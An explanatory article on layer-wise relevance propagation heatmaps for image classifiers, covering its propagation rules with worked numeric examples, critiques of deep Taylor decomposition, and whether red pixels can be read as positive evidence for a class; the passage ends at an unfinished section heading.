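# Layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps as positive evidence for image classifier decisions, and how to test them

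## Class scores, heatmaps and the claim that red means evidence

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains an image classifier's output on a particular image. It takes the score that the classifier gives one class, such as "cat", and divides it among the pixels. Each pixel receives a signed share, called its relevance. The relevances form a heatmap over the image, usually with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and interpreted red pixels as evidence that the class is present and blue pixels as evidence that it is not. Many users still read the heatmaps this way. Whether this interpretation is correct depends partly on what the class score measures, which is not as obvious as it seems.

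### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three, for red, green and blue), and passes the list through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. If neuron $j$ receives inputs $x_i$ through weights $w_{ij}$ and has bias $b_j$, its output is

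$$x_j = g(z_j), \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j .$$

A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $g(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1 has the sum 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so its output is 0. If the second input is lowered to 1, the sum and the output are both 1.

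The last layer outputs one number for each class, called the class score or logit. One network that Bach and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took in 784 pixel values (28 × 28), passed them through two layers of 400 neurons (with the hyperbolic tangent in place of ReLU) and produced ten scores, one per digit. It classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly.

Class scores can be any size and need not add up to anything. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which gives class $c$ with score $S_c$ the probability

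$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} .$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, so the probability of "cat" also depends on the scores for "dog" and "fox". A third quantity, the margin, is the score of one class minus the score of a named rival. The score, probability and margin can change quite independently, as a made-up classifier with three classes shows.

| Change to the scores | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin of cat over dog | Probability of cat |
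|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All three rise by 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dog falls by 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Cat rises by 1, dog by 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fox rises by 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 |

When all three scores rise by the same amount, the cat score is 50% higher but the decision is unchanged. When only the dog score falls, the probability of a cat rises sharply although the cat score stays the same. The cat score can even rise while the probability of a cat drops. A pixel that raises the cat score therefore does not necessarily support the decision "cat".

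*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, gives the usual reason for explaining a class's score rather than its probability. They wanted to generate an image that a network would rate as highly as possible for a chosen class, and an algorithm that maximises the probability can succeed just by lowering the other classes' scores. Maximising the raw score keeps the optimisation focused on the chosen class. Bach and colleagues likewise computed their digit heatmaps from the last layer's scores, before softmax.

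The drawback is that a raw score may contain a component that affects no decision. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients of the individual scores arbitrarily. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with an altered version of VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but the heatmaps of its raw scores are strongly distorted. The demonstration uses Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, but the problem extends to LRP because, if the relevances add up to the score, a quantity added to every score must appear somewhere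 in the heatmap. The altered network is contrived, and ordinary training may never produce one like it, but it shows that "raised the score for cat" and "favoured cat over the alternatives" are different claims.

### What contributed, and what would change the score

LRP is an attribution method, meaning that it gives each input feature, here each pixel, a number for its importance to the model's output on one input. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) distinguish several families of such methods in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with small changes to each input. Decomposition methods, such as LRP, split the output itself into parts and pass them back, layer by layer, to the pixels.

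Contributions and gradients can rank pixels differently even in a linear model. Suppose a score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and that in some image $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 4$. The score is 2.3, of which the first pixel contributes 0.3 and the second 2.0. But the gradient is larger for the first pixel, 3 against 0.5, because a small change to that pixel would move the score six times as far as the same change to the second.

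In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue that an explanation of a classifier's decision should identify, for example, "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image". Partial derivatives instead show what change would make the image belong more or less to the category car. The saliency maps that Samek and colleagues compare with LRP don't show even the direction of that change, because they record only the size of the gradient over a pixel's colour channels.

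Bach and colleagues similarly objected that the slope of a function at a point has no direct relation to its value there. They wanted to explain that value, measured from a neutral state at which the score is zero. The gradient may point towards a nearby peak where the score is higher still, and so give little information about how the image differs from one on which the classifier is undecided.

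These objections are fair when a gradient is used to show what contributed to the score. A gradient measures only how the score responds to a small change in a pixel, which anyone can check by changing the pixel slightly and recomputing the score. A pixel's contribution is obvious only when contributions simply add, as in the two-pixel example. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, because whether a ReLU passes a sum on depends on everything in the sum, and there are many ways to divide the final score. LRP divides it using a propagation rule, the formula that splits each neuron's relevance among its inputs, and different rules can give noticeably different heatmaps for the same image and class.

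### The claim of 2015

The original setting is a classifier with a single output $f(x)$ and a threshold at zero, where $f(x) > 0$ denotes that the learned structure is present in the image $x$. Bach and colleagues look for relevances $R_d$, one for each pixel $d$, such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d .$$

They write that a negative $R_d$ "contributes evidence against the presence of a structure which is to be classified", and that a positive $R_d$ contributes evidence for its presence. This is the first form of the positive-evidence interpretation.

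Bach and colleagues require positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. They note that relevances can sum to the classifier's score without meeting this requirement. In their counterexample, they divide a linear classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. The shares add up to the score, but every share has the same sign as the score, so when the score is positive, pixels that lowered it also appear red. They call this an unrealistic interpretation for many classification problems and prefer a division in which the sign of each pixel's relevance depends on its own term.

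Zero is a natural threshold for a detector that answers "cat" or "no cat", but not for a network that ends in softmax. Such a network picks the class with the largest score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its output. Bach and colleagues move from the detector to the many-class network in the same paper, and still speak of evidence for and against.

Bach and colleagues trained a classifier (of an older type than a neural network) to recognise polygons, and applied it to an image containing polygons and circles. Pixels near the polygons came out yellow to red, pixels near the circles light blue, and the empty areas green, which stands for values near zero. The colours are relative because they divided all the values by the largest absolute value in the image before applying the colours. The deepest red therefore marks the strongest pixel in that image, even if it is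 weak compared with pixels in another image.

In a heatmap of a handwritten 4 for the class "4", the gap at the top has strong positive relevance because it is blank. In a heatmap of the same digit for the class "9", the gap has negative relevance because a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop. White pixels had the value −1 rather than 0 in this experiment, which allowed blank pixels to contribute to the score. Red in a heatmap also doesn't mean that the classifier accepted the class. When Bach and colleagues computed the relevance of a handwritten 2 to the class "6", the lower part of the digit was strongly positive, but the negative relevance of the arc at the top, which a 6 does not have, outweighed it and the score was negative.

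With a network trained on ImageNet, the heatmap for a tabby cat showed positive relevance on the fur and on the road beneath the animal, where the surface had a similar colour and texture. "Evidence" in these examples means whatever counts in favour of the class for this classifier, sensible or not. A red patch of road is therefore consistent with reading red as evidence, provided that the road did count in favour of "tabby cat".

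Later papers state the claim more directly. Samek and colleagues, a group that includes most of LRP's inventors, write that the heatmap's values have "a clear interpretation as evidence for or against a category". Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) give the same reading of the signs when they define relevance in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*. Researchers outside that circle make the claim too. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) explain that positive relevance marks the regions responsible for increasing the chosen logit, and add that "they represent positive evidence for the class associated with the logit". The table of cats, dogs and foxes shows that the second statement is not a paraphrase of the first, although they present it as one. It remains to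 be seen whether even the first is true of the regions that LRP marks.

### What an auditor does with a heatmap

Someone who audits a classifier wants to know whether it gives its answers for acceptable reasons, and high accuracy on a test set does not show this. Bassi and colleagues describe COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays, where many early datasets took the images of different classes from different hospitals. A network could learn to tell the hospitals apart by features of the image background. Some networks reached accuracies close to 100% on test images from the same sources, but their performance collapsed on X-rays from other hospitals. Such a feature is usually called a shortcut, or a "Clever Hans" feature, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from the people around it.

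Bach and colleagues offered heatmaps as a way for a human expert to verify a classifier's decisions and expose shortcuts one image at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) has a typical example, a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling after training on images in which a watermark was a clue to the class. In the heatmaps for "smiling", a bold watermark is a strong positive indicator, and the classifier sometimes ignores the shape of the mouth. In one heatmap for "not smiling", the mouth counts in favour of the class and the watermark counts against it. An auditor who accepts the positive-evidence interpretation will conclude that the classifier relies on the watermark and will want the classifier retrained.

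That inference can fail in both directions. If red can appear where the classifier does not rely on the image, the auditor may reject a sound model or spend weeks removing a shortcut that was never there. The opposite mistake is probably worse. The standard practice is to explain the winning class's score, but Bassi and colleagues point out that an image background may change the decision by lowering only the losing classes' scores, as when the dog score fell by 2 in the table. The winning class's heatmap may then show nothing in the background, and the auditor passes a model that depends on it. The same paper repeats the positive-evidence claim. The claim and the warning are consistent, because a pixel's relevance to one class's score differs from its relevance to the decision, but a reader who takes in only the claim could easily miss the background's influence.

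People often want reassurance from these heatmaps. Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, trained a small network on 64 × 64 pixel X-rays and reached 95.7% accuracy over three classes. They describe one variant of LRP as highlighting "only features supporting the predicted class", and present interpretable explanations as a step towards trustworthy medical imaging. They also measured how well the highlighted pixels coincided with the lungs, dividing the area of overlap by the total area covered by either. The best of the methods they compared reached about 0.77. A high figure means that the red lies in an anatomically sensible place, but it doesn't show whether the pixels there raised the score for COVID-19.

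More seriously, judging a heatmap by how sensible it looks fails when the classifier uses a shortcut, because a viewer would reject an accurate heatmap and accept a false one. Samek and colleagues ask what makes a heatmap "good" and note that people tend to judge it by their prior ideas of what is relevant. Bach and colleagues had already conceded that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap beyond looking at it. As a starting point, they proposed altering the highlighted pixels and observing how the classifier's output changes.

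The positive-evidence interpretation holds only if a pixel with positive relevance has a real effect on the class score, measured against a stated alternative to what the pixel shows, and that effect favours the named class rather than raising all class scores together. Does LRP's way of dividing a score guarantee either condition? If not, how could someone with a classifier, an image and a red patch test whether both conditions hold in that case?

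## How LRP divides a class score among the pixels

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a few constraints, which different propagation rules can satisfy. The rules differ mainly in how they treat inputs that lowered a neuron's value, and this choice largely determines which pixels appear red in the heatmap.

### Conservation

LRP starts at the output. The neuron for the explained class receives relevance equal to its score, and the neurons for the other classes receive zero. The method then works back through the network one layer at a time, and the relevances in every layer must add up to the same total:

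$$S_c = \cdots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \cdots = \sum_d R_d .$$

Here $j$ indexes the neurons of one layer, $i$ those of the layer below, and $d$ the pixels. This requirement is called conservation.

To meet it, Bach and colleagues split relevance into messages. The message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to its input $i$. The messages that a neuron sends down must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above:

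$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} .$$

Summing all the messages between two layers by sender gives the upper layer's total relevance, and summing them by receiver gives the lower layer's. These totals are equal because both sums include the same messages, so any rule for the messages that satisfies both equations conserves relevance all the way down to the pixels.

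Conservation by itself is a weak requirement. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two heatmaps that satisfy it for any network. One gives every pixel an equal share of the score, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Conservation doesn't guarantee correct signs either. If two pixels contribute 5 and −3 to a linear score of 2, dividing the score in proportion to their absolute values gives them 1.25 and 0.75. These shares add up to 2, but the pixel that lowered the score now has a positive share and appears red.

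Bach and colleagues propose a rule that reverses the sign of a message when an input works against the neuron's overall sum. But they explicitly leave this reversal out of the definition of LRP, so a method can fully meet that definition and still use red for pixels that lowered the score.

### Dividing in proportion to contributions

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. With $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ and $z_j$ for the whole sum,

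$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

If a neuron's sum and relevance are both positive, an input that lowered the sum receives negative relevance. If the sum is positive but the relevance is negative, because the neuron counted against the class, the signs reverse and an input that raised the sum receives negative relevance.

A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let

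$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3), \qquad S = 3h_1 - h_2 ,$$

and let the inputs be (2, 1, 1). Then $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, and the score is 3 − 2 = 1.

LRP-0 gives $h_1$ a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of −2, which are their contributions to the score. The sum inside $h_1$ consists of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 becomes 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The sum inside $h_2$ consists of 1 from each of its inputs, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ receive −1 each. Altogether the inputs receive (6, −4, −1), which adds up to the score of 1.

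The relevance of $x_1$ is six times the score and twice the drop in the score when $x_1$ is set to zero. Conservation constrains only the sum of the relevances, so large negative relevances can cancel a large positive one.

### LRP-0 as gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives each input its value multiplied by the gradient of the score. To see why, let $c_j = R_j / x_j$ be the relevance of a neuron per unit of its output. An active ReLU neuron outputs its sum unchanged, so $x_j = z_j$. Adding up the messages to input $i$ then gives

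$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i = \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j .$$

Inactive neurons output zero, receive no relevance and drop out of the sum. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient by the same recursion:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} .$$

Both recursions start from 1 at the class score, so they agree in every layer, and

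$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} .$$

This holds for the small network, whose score is $3x_1 - 4x_2 - x_3$ as long as both hidden neurons stay active. Multiplying the gradient (3, −4, −1) by the inputs (2, 1, 1) gives (6, −4, −1) again.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the equivalence of LRP-epsilon and gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases among the known reductions of one attribution method to another. LRP-epsilon adds a small constant to the denominator, and the match is exact only as that constant goes to zero. The result is awkward for LRP, whose inventors argued at length against gradients. Multiplying by the input answers part of their complaint, because the products add up to the score and the gradients alone don't. But the product measures each pixel against zero, so a pixel whose value is exactly zero receives no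 relevance under LRP-0, however strongly the score depends on it. Whether zero means black, white or average grey depends on how the images were prepared.

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues derive the same product in another way and describe its problems. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the whole image towards zero deactivates no neurons, so the score shrinks in proportion. An image dimmed almost to zero can therefore serve as a neutral reference, and the heatmap conserves the score. But this reference is usually far from the actual image, and they attribute "spurious negative relevance scores" to that distance. The gradient of a deep network also varies erratically between nearby inputs, an effect known as shattered gradients, which makes the product noisy.

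### Biases and stabilisers

Most real networks have biases, and a bias is not an input that could receive relevance. If the sum $z_j$ in LRP-0 includes the bias, the messages from neuron $j$ add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right) .$$

When the bias has the same sign as the sum, it absorbs the rest of the neuron's relevance. When the signs differ, the inputs receive more relevance in total than the neuron had.

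Suppose that $h_1$ in the small network has a bias of 1. It then outputs 2 instead of 1, and the score rises from 1 to 4. LRP-0 gives $h_1$ a relevance of 6. Half of that stays with the bias, and the inputs receive (6, −4, −1) exactly as before, because LRP-0 still equals gradient times input and the gradient hasn't changed. Relevance is no longer conserved, since the inputs' relevances add up to 1 but the score is 4.

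We can restore the total by leaving the bias out of the denominator. The relevances become (12, −7, −1), which add up to 4, but the heatmap now attributes to the inputs a constant that doesn't depend on them. Bach and colleagues mention a similar option, spreading the bias's share over the inputs.

LRP-0 has a numerical weakness too. A neuron whose contributions are 10 and −9.9 has a sum of only 0.1, so it passes on 100 times its relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. When LRP-0 runs through the whole network this does little harm, because a neuron with a small output has a correspondingly small relevance (it is the output times the gradient). If a different rule in the layers above has given the neuron a large relevance, the amplification is real. LRP-epsilon therefore adds a stabiliser $\varepsilon$ that keeps the denominator away from zero:

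$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

LRP-epsilon shrinks each relevance message without changing its sign. In a neuron with no bias, whose weighted inputs sum to $z_j$, the stabiliser absorbs a fraction $\varepsilon/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a neuron loses 1% of its relevance if its sum is 10 and 91% if its sum is 0.01. The rule therefore most reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, almost no relevance reaches the pixels.

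### Treating negative contributions separately

The remaining rules for hidden layers depart from plain proportions. LRP-alpha-beta divides the relevance twice, once among the inputs that raised the sum and once among those that lowered it. Let $z_{ij}^+$ be the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ the same for negative contributions. Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

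Both fractions are positive, so when a neuron has positive relevance, the inputs that raise its activation together receive $\alpha$ times that relevance, and the inputs that lower it together receive $-\beta$ times it. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus between the two terms and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the setting called alpha 2, beta 1 here is alpha 2, beta −1 in their notation. Their worked example sets both parameters to one half, so inputs that lowered a neuron's activation receive a positive share of its positive relevance. This contradicts the meaning they gave the signs a few pages earlier.

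The z-plus rule is the special case of alpha 1 and beta 0:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j .$$

This rule assigns no relevance to negative contributions. If the class score is positive, a heatmap computed with it has no blue, whatever the network computes.

LRP-gamma lies between LRP-0 and the z-plus rule. It adds $\gamma$ times the positive part of each weight before dividing:

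$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j .$$

For inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of ReLU neurons, LRP-gamma enlarges the positive contributions and leaves the negative ones unchanged. At $\gamma = 0$ the rule is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a Julia implementation, gives defaults of 0.25 for $\gamma$ and alpha 2, beta 1 for LRP-alpha-beta.

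Applied to the small network without biases, with the same rule in both layers, the rules give these relevances:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 4.96 | −3.35 | −0.87 | 0.75 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 3.57 | −2.00 | −0.57 | 1 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 100$ | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, alpha 2, beta 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
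| z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All six rows are explanations of the same score, for the same network and input. $x_1$ receives the most relevance in every row, but the relevance of $x_2$ ranges from strongly negative to zero.

With alpha 2 and beta 1, the input relevances sum to zero because of $h_2$. In the top layer, $h_1$ receives 2 and $h_2$ receives −1, which add up to the score. Then $h_1$ passes 4 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, a total of 2. But $h_2$ has no negative inputs to take the beta part, so its two inputs share alpha times its relevance, or −2, which is twice what it received. The rule conserves relevance only at neurons that have inputs of both signs, and the formula doesn't guarantee that every neuron does. An implementation has to handle the other neurons separately or accept the discrepancy.

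### Pixels, and different rules at different depths

The z-plus rule and LRP-gamma make sense for inputs that cannot be negative. Pixel values often can be, because standard preparation subtracts an average colour. For the first layer there is a rule for inputs that lie between a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$, often called the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \left(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^-\right)}\, R_j .$$

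The numerator is the difference between the pixel's actual contribution and the lowest contribution it could have made. The lowest contribution comes from the darkest value if the weight is positive and from the brightest value if it is negative. The difference is never negative, so every pixel receives a share with the same sign as the neuron's relevance. This includes pixels that lowered the neuron's sum but could have lowered it further.

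Practitioners usually combine several of these rules in one network. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, applies them to VGG-16, a standard network with 16 layers of weights. It uses LRP-0 in the top layers and LRP-epsilon in the upper convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below. The stabiliser in LRP-epsilon is set to a quarter of the typical size of the sums in the layer. The lower convolutional layers use LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$, and the pixel layer uses the rule for bounded inputs.

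The reasons for mixing rules come from how each one behaves. Applying LRP-0 at every layer gives gradient times input, which is noisy. The z-plus rule gives smooth heatmaps when used throughout, but they tend to look much the same whichever class is being explained. LRP-0 suits the layers near the output because it keeps negative contributions in full, and these matter where neurons separate one class from another. In lower layers, many contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, and LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma damp the large positive and negative messages that result. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they don't determine the layer at which to switch rules or whether $\gamma$ should be 0.25 or 1.

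LRP also needs a rule for max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of a small group of inputs and discard the others. Bach and colleagues treat the maximum as the limit of a family of averages, and in that limit the largest input receives all the relevance. Montavon instead follows a later recommendation to treat max-pooling as average pooling when propagating relevance backward. The smaller inputs then also receive relevance, even though their values didn't affect the neuron's output and slightly different values wouldn't have either.

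Montavon's guide uses a photograph of a castle as its example. The network gives "castle" a score of 11.03, "church" 9.52, and "traffic light" 7.06, because there is a traffic light in the scene. In the heatmap for "castle", the building's outline is red, while the traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue. Montavon takes the blue regions to have a negative effect on the castle neuron. That may well be right, but their colour also depends on the mixture of rules. With the z-plus rule in all the hidden layers and the same rule for the pixels, the sign and the roof could only have been red or blank.

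### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues describe the original choice among propagation rules as mainly heuristic. Deep Taylor decomposition was their attempt to derive the rules from a principle. It uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near some point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. They expand the score $f$ around a root point $\tilde x$, an input at which the score is zero:

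$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p) .$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel. In one illustration, a network detects buildings and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they receive relevance.

A single linear expansion around a root rarely works for a whole deep network. Bach and colleagues found that a search for a nearby root can end at an image that looks identical to the original, which gives an uninformative heatmap. Samek and colleagues add that a single linear expansion cannot capture inputs that matter only jointly, as $x$ and $y$ do in the product $xy$ near zero.

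Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each neuron. The function to expand is the neuron's relevance, seen as a function of the layer below, and each neuron has its own root point. For a single ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its output, roots are easy to find. Montavon and colleagues obtain the z-plus rule by shrinking all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero, and leaving the other inputs alone. That happens at $t = z_j / \sum_k z_{kj}^+$, and the Taylor term for an input with a positive weight is

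$$w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde x_i) = w_{ij}\, t\, x_i = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, z_j ,$$

which is the z-plus message. An input with a negative weight has the same value in the image and at the root, so its term is zero. In other words, the z-plus rule ignores negative contributions because its reference point keeps them in place.

Other root points lead to other rules. If inputs can take any value, choosing the nearest root in Euclidean distance gives each input a share proportional to its squared weight, which Montavon and colleagues call the $w^2$-rule. If pixels have a lowest and a highest value, choosing a root on the line from the input towards the least favourable pixel values gives the rule for bounded inputs.

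The neuron $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows how much depends on this choice. Its inputs are 2 and 1 and its output is 1. Suppose that its relevance is also 1, and that pixel values run from 0 to 4:

| Rule | Root point $(\tilde x_1, \tilde x_2)$ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| z-plus rule | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $w^2$-rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
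| Bounded inputs, 0 to 4 | (1.6, 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The neuron's output is zero at all four root points, and each pair of relevances adds up to 1. But the relevance of $x_2$ goes from negative through zero to positive, and in the last row it is larger than that of $x_1$. All four values are correct for their respective root points. A value of 1 for $x_2$ reduces the neuron's output compared with a value of 0, but lets the neuron fire compared with a value of 1.6. We can't interpret the sign of a pixel's relevance without knowing what the pixel is compared with, and a heatmap doesn't show this.

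The derivation is sound for a network with one hidden layer of such neurons if their outputs add up to the score and no bias is positive. Montavon and colleagues prove that the rules then conserve the score and never give a pixel negative relevance. They trained a network of this kind to output 100 if a pair of handwritten digits included one from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. With the $w^2$-rule and the rule for bounded inputs, the average gap between the score and the total relevance was 0.0, compared with 24.5 for a single Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root. They also say that ruling out negative relevance means assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The absence of blue in such a heatmap is therefore an assumption of the method and gives no information about the image.

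In deeper networks, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it and on the layer below. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as the neuron's output multiplied by a factor that comes mostly from the layers above. To apply the rules for a single hidden layer, one has to treat that factor as constant when the neuron's inputs change.

### What the Taylor argument does not justify

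Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the derivation holds for deep networks. They start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region the slope may be quite different, and there is no bound on the error. The regions can be tiny, since in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

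Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish between root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly and root points that move with it. If they stay fixed, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, which extends an observation about LRP-0 that they credit to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016. If they move, the theory can justify any heatmap. This is because the relevance in one layer depends on that layer's root points, and the expansion in the layer below differentiates that relevance, so the result includes the rate at which the root points move. The theory does not constrain that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any relevances.

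The root points behind the z-plus rule, the $w^2$-rule and the rule for bounded inputs all depend on the input. For example, both coordinates of the z-plus root for $h_1$ equal $x_2$. The more damaging of the two results therefore applies to the rules that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to support.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the practical version of the method, which treats the factor from above as fixed. This version doesn't ensure that root points stay inside the right region, and in a small network they tested, a substantial number of samples had root points outside it. They contrast deep Taylor decomposition, which has no comparable uniqueness result, with Shapley values, a method from game theory that is the only way of sharing out credit that satisfies four stated axioms.

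Despite this criticism, the z-plus rule still computes a definite quantity, and its heatmaps may or may not agree with what the network does. But a user can't cite Taylor's theorem as a reason to believe them. Advocates of LRP have often done so, and Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 paper by Holzinger and colleagues that calls the method trustworthy and robust because of its "theoretical underpinning". Without that support, the argument for using a rule in a deep network has to come from tests on the network itself.

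### How large relevances can get

A more modest kind of theory asks only about the size of the numbers. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove limits on the total positive and the total negative relevance in a layer. For LRP-alpha-beta, starting from a relevance of 1 at the output and going back $t$ layers, the positive relevances add up to at most

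$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t ,$$

and, for positive $\beta$, the negative ones to no less than $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$. To apply the limits to a particular heatmap, multiply them by the class score.

For the z-plus rule, where $\beta$ is zero, Binder and colleagues show that no relevance is negative and the total stays between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the upper bound rises from 2 after one layer to 8 after two and more than 500,000 after ten. Real networks may stay far below this bound, and some steps in the proof are loose. Still, conservation allows the red in a heatmap to add up to many times the class score, provided that the blue cancels the excess.

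These limits do not depend on the network's weights. If every weight into a neuron grows tenfold, the numerator and denominator of each fraction in LRP-alpha-beta both grow tenfold, so the shares stay the same. The corresponding limit for gradients is a product of the sizes of the weights in all the layers, which can be very large.

The theorem covers LRP-gamma only when $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and large enough that the negative contributions to a neuron never exceed the positive ones by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ or more. Montavon's guide and Julia-XAI's defaults use 0.25, so the theorem doesn't apply to LRP-gamma as people commonly use it. Binder and colleagues ran their experiments with $\gamma$ set to 100 and 1,000, and say they did not check whether the condition on the contributions held.

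The experiments measured how quickly the average heatmap for an image stabilizes as more altered copies of the image are included. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared two separate averages, each over 25 to 100 copies with added noise or shifted colours, and measured the distance between them. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with noise and 25 copies, the median distance was 447 times larger for squared gradients than for the z-plus rule, and 69 times larger than for alpha 2, beta 1. Most of this difference came from scale, and the ratios fell to 2.2 and 1.0 when all the averages were rescaled to the same overall length. The z-plus rule was still more stable than squared gradients, while alpha 2, beta 1 had no advantage with 25 copies and a small one with more. This stability is useful for averaging heatmaps, but it doesn't show whether the stable pattern is in the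 right place.

### From numbers to colours

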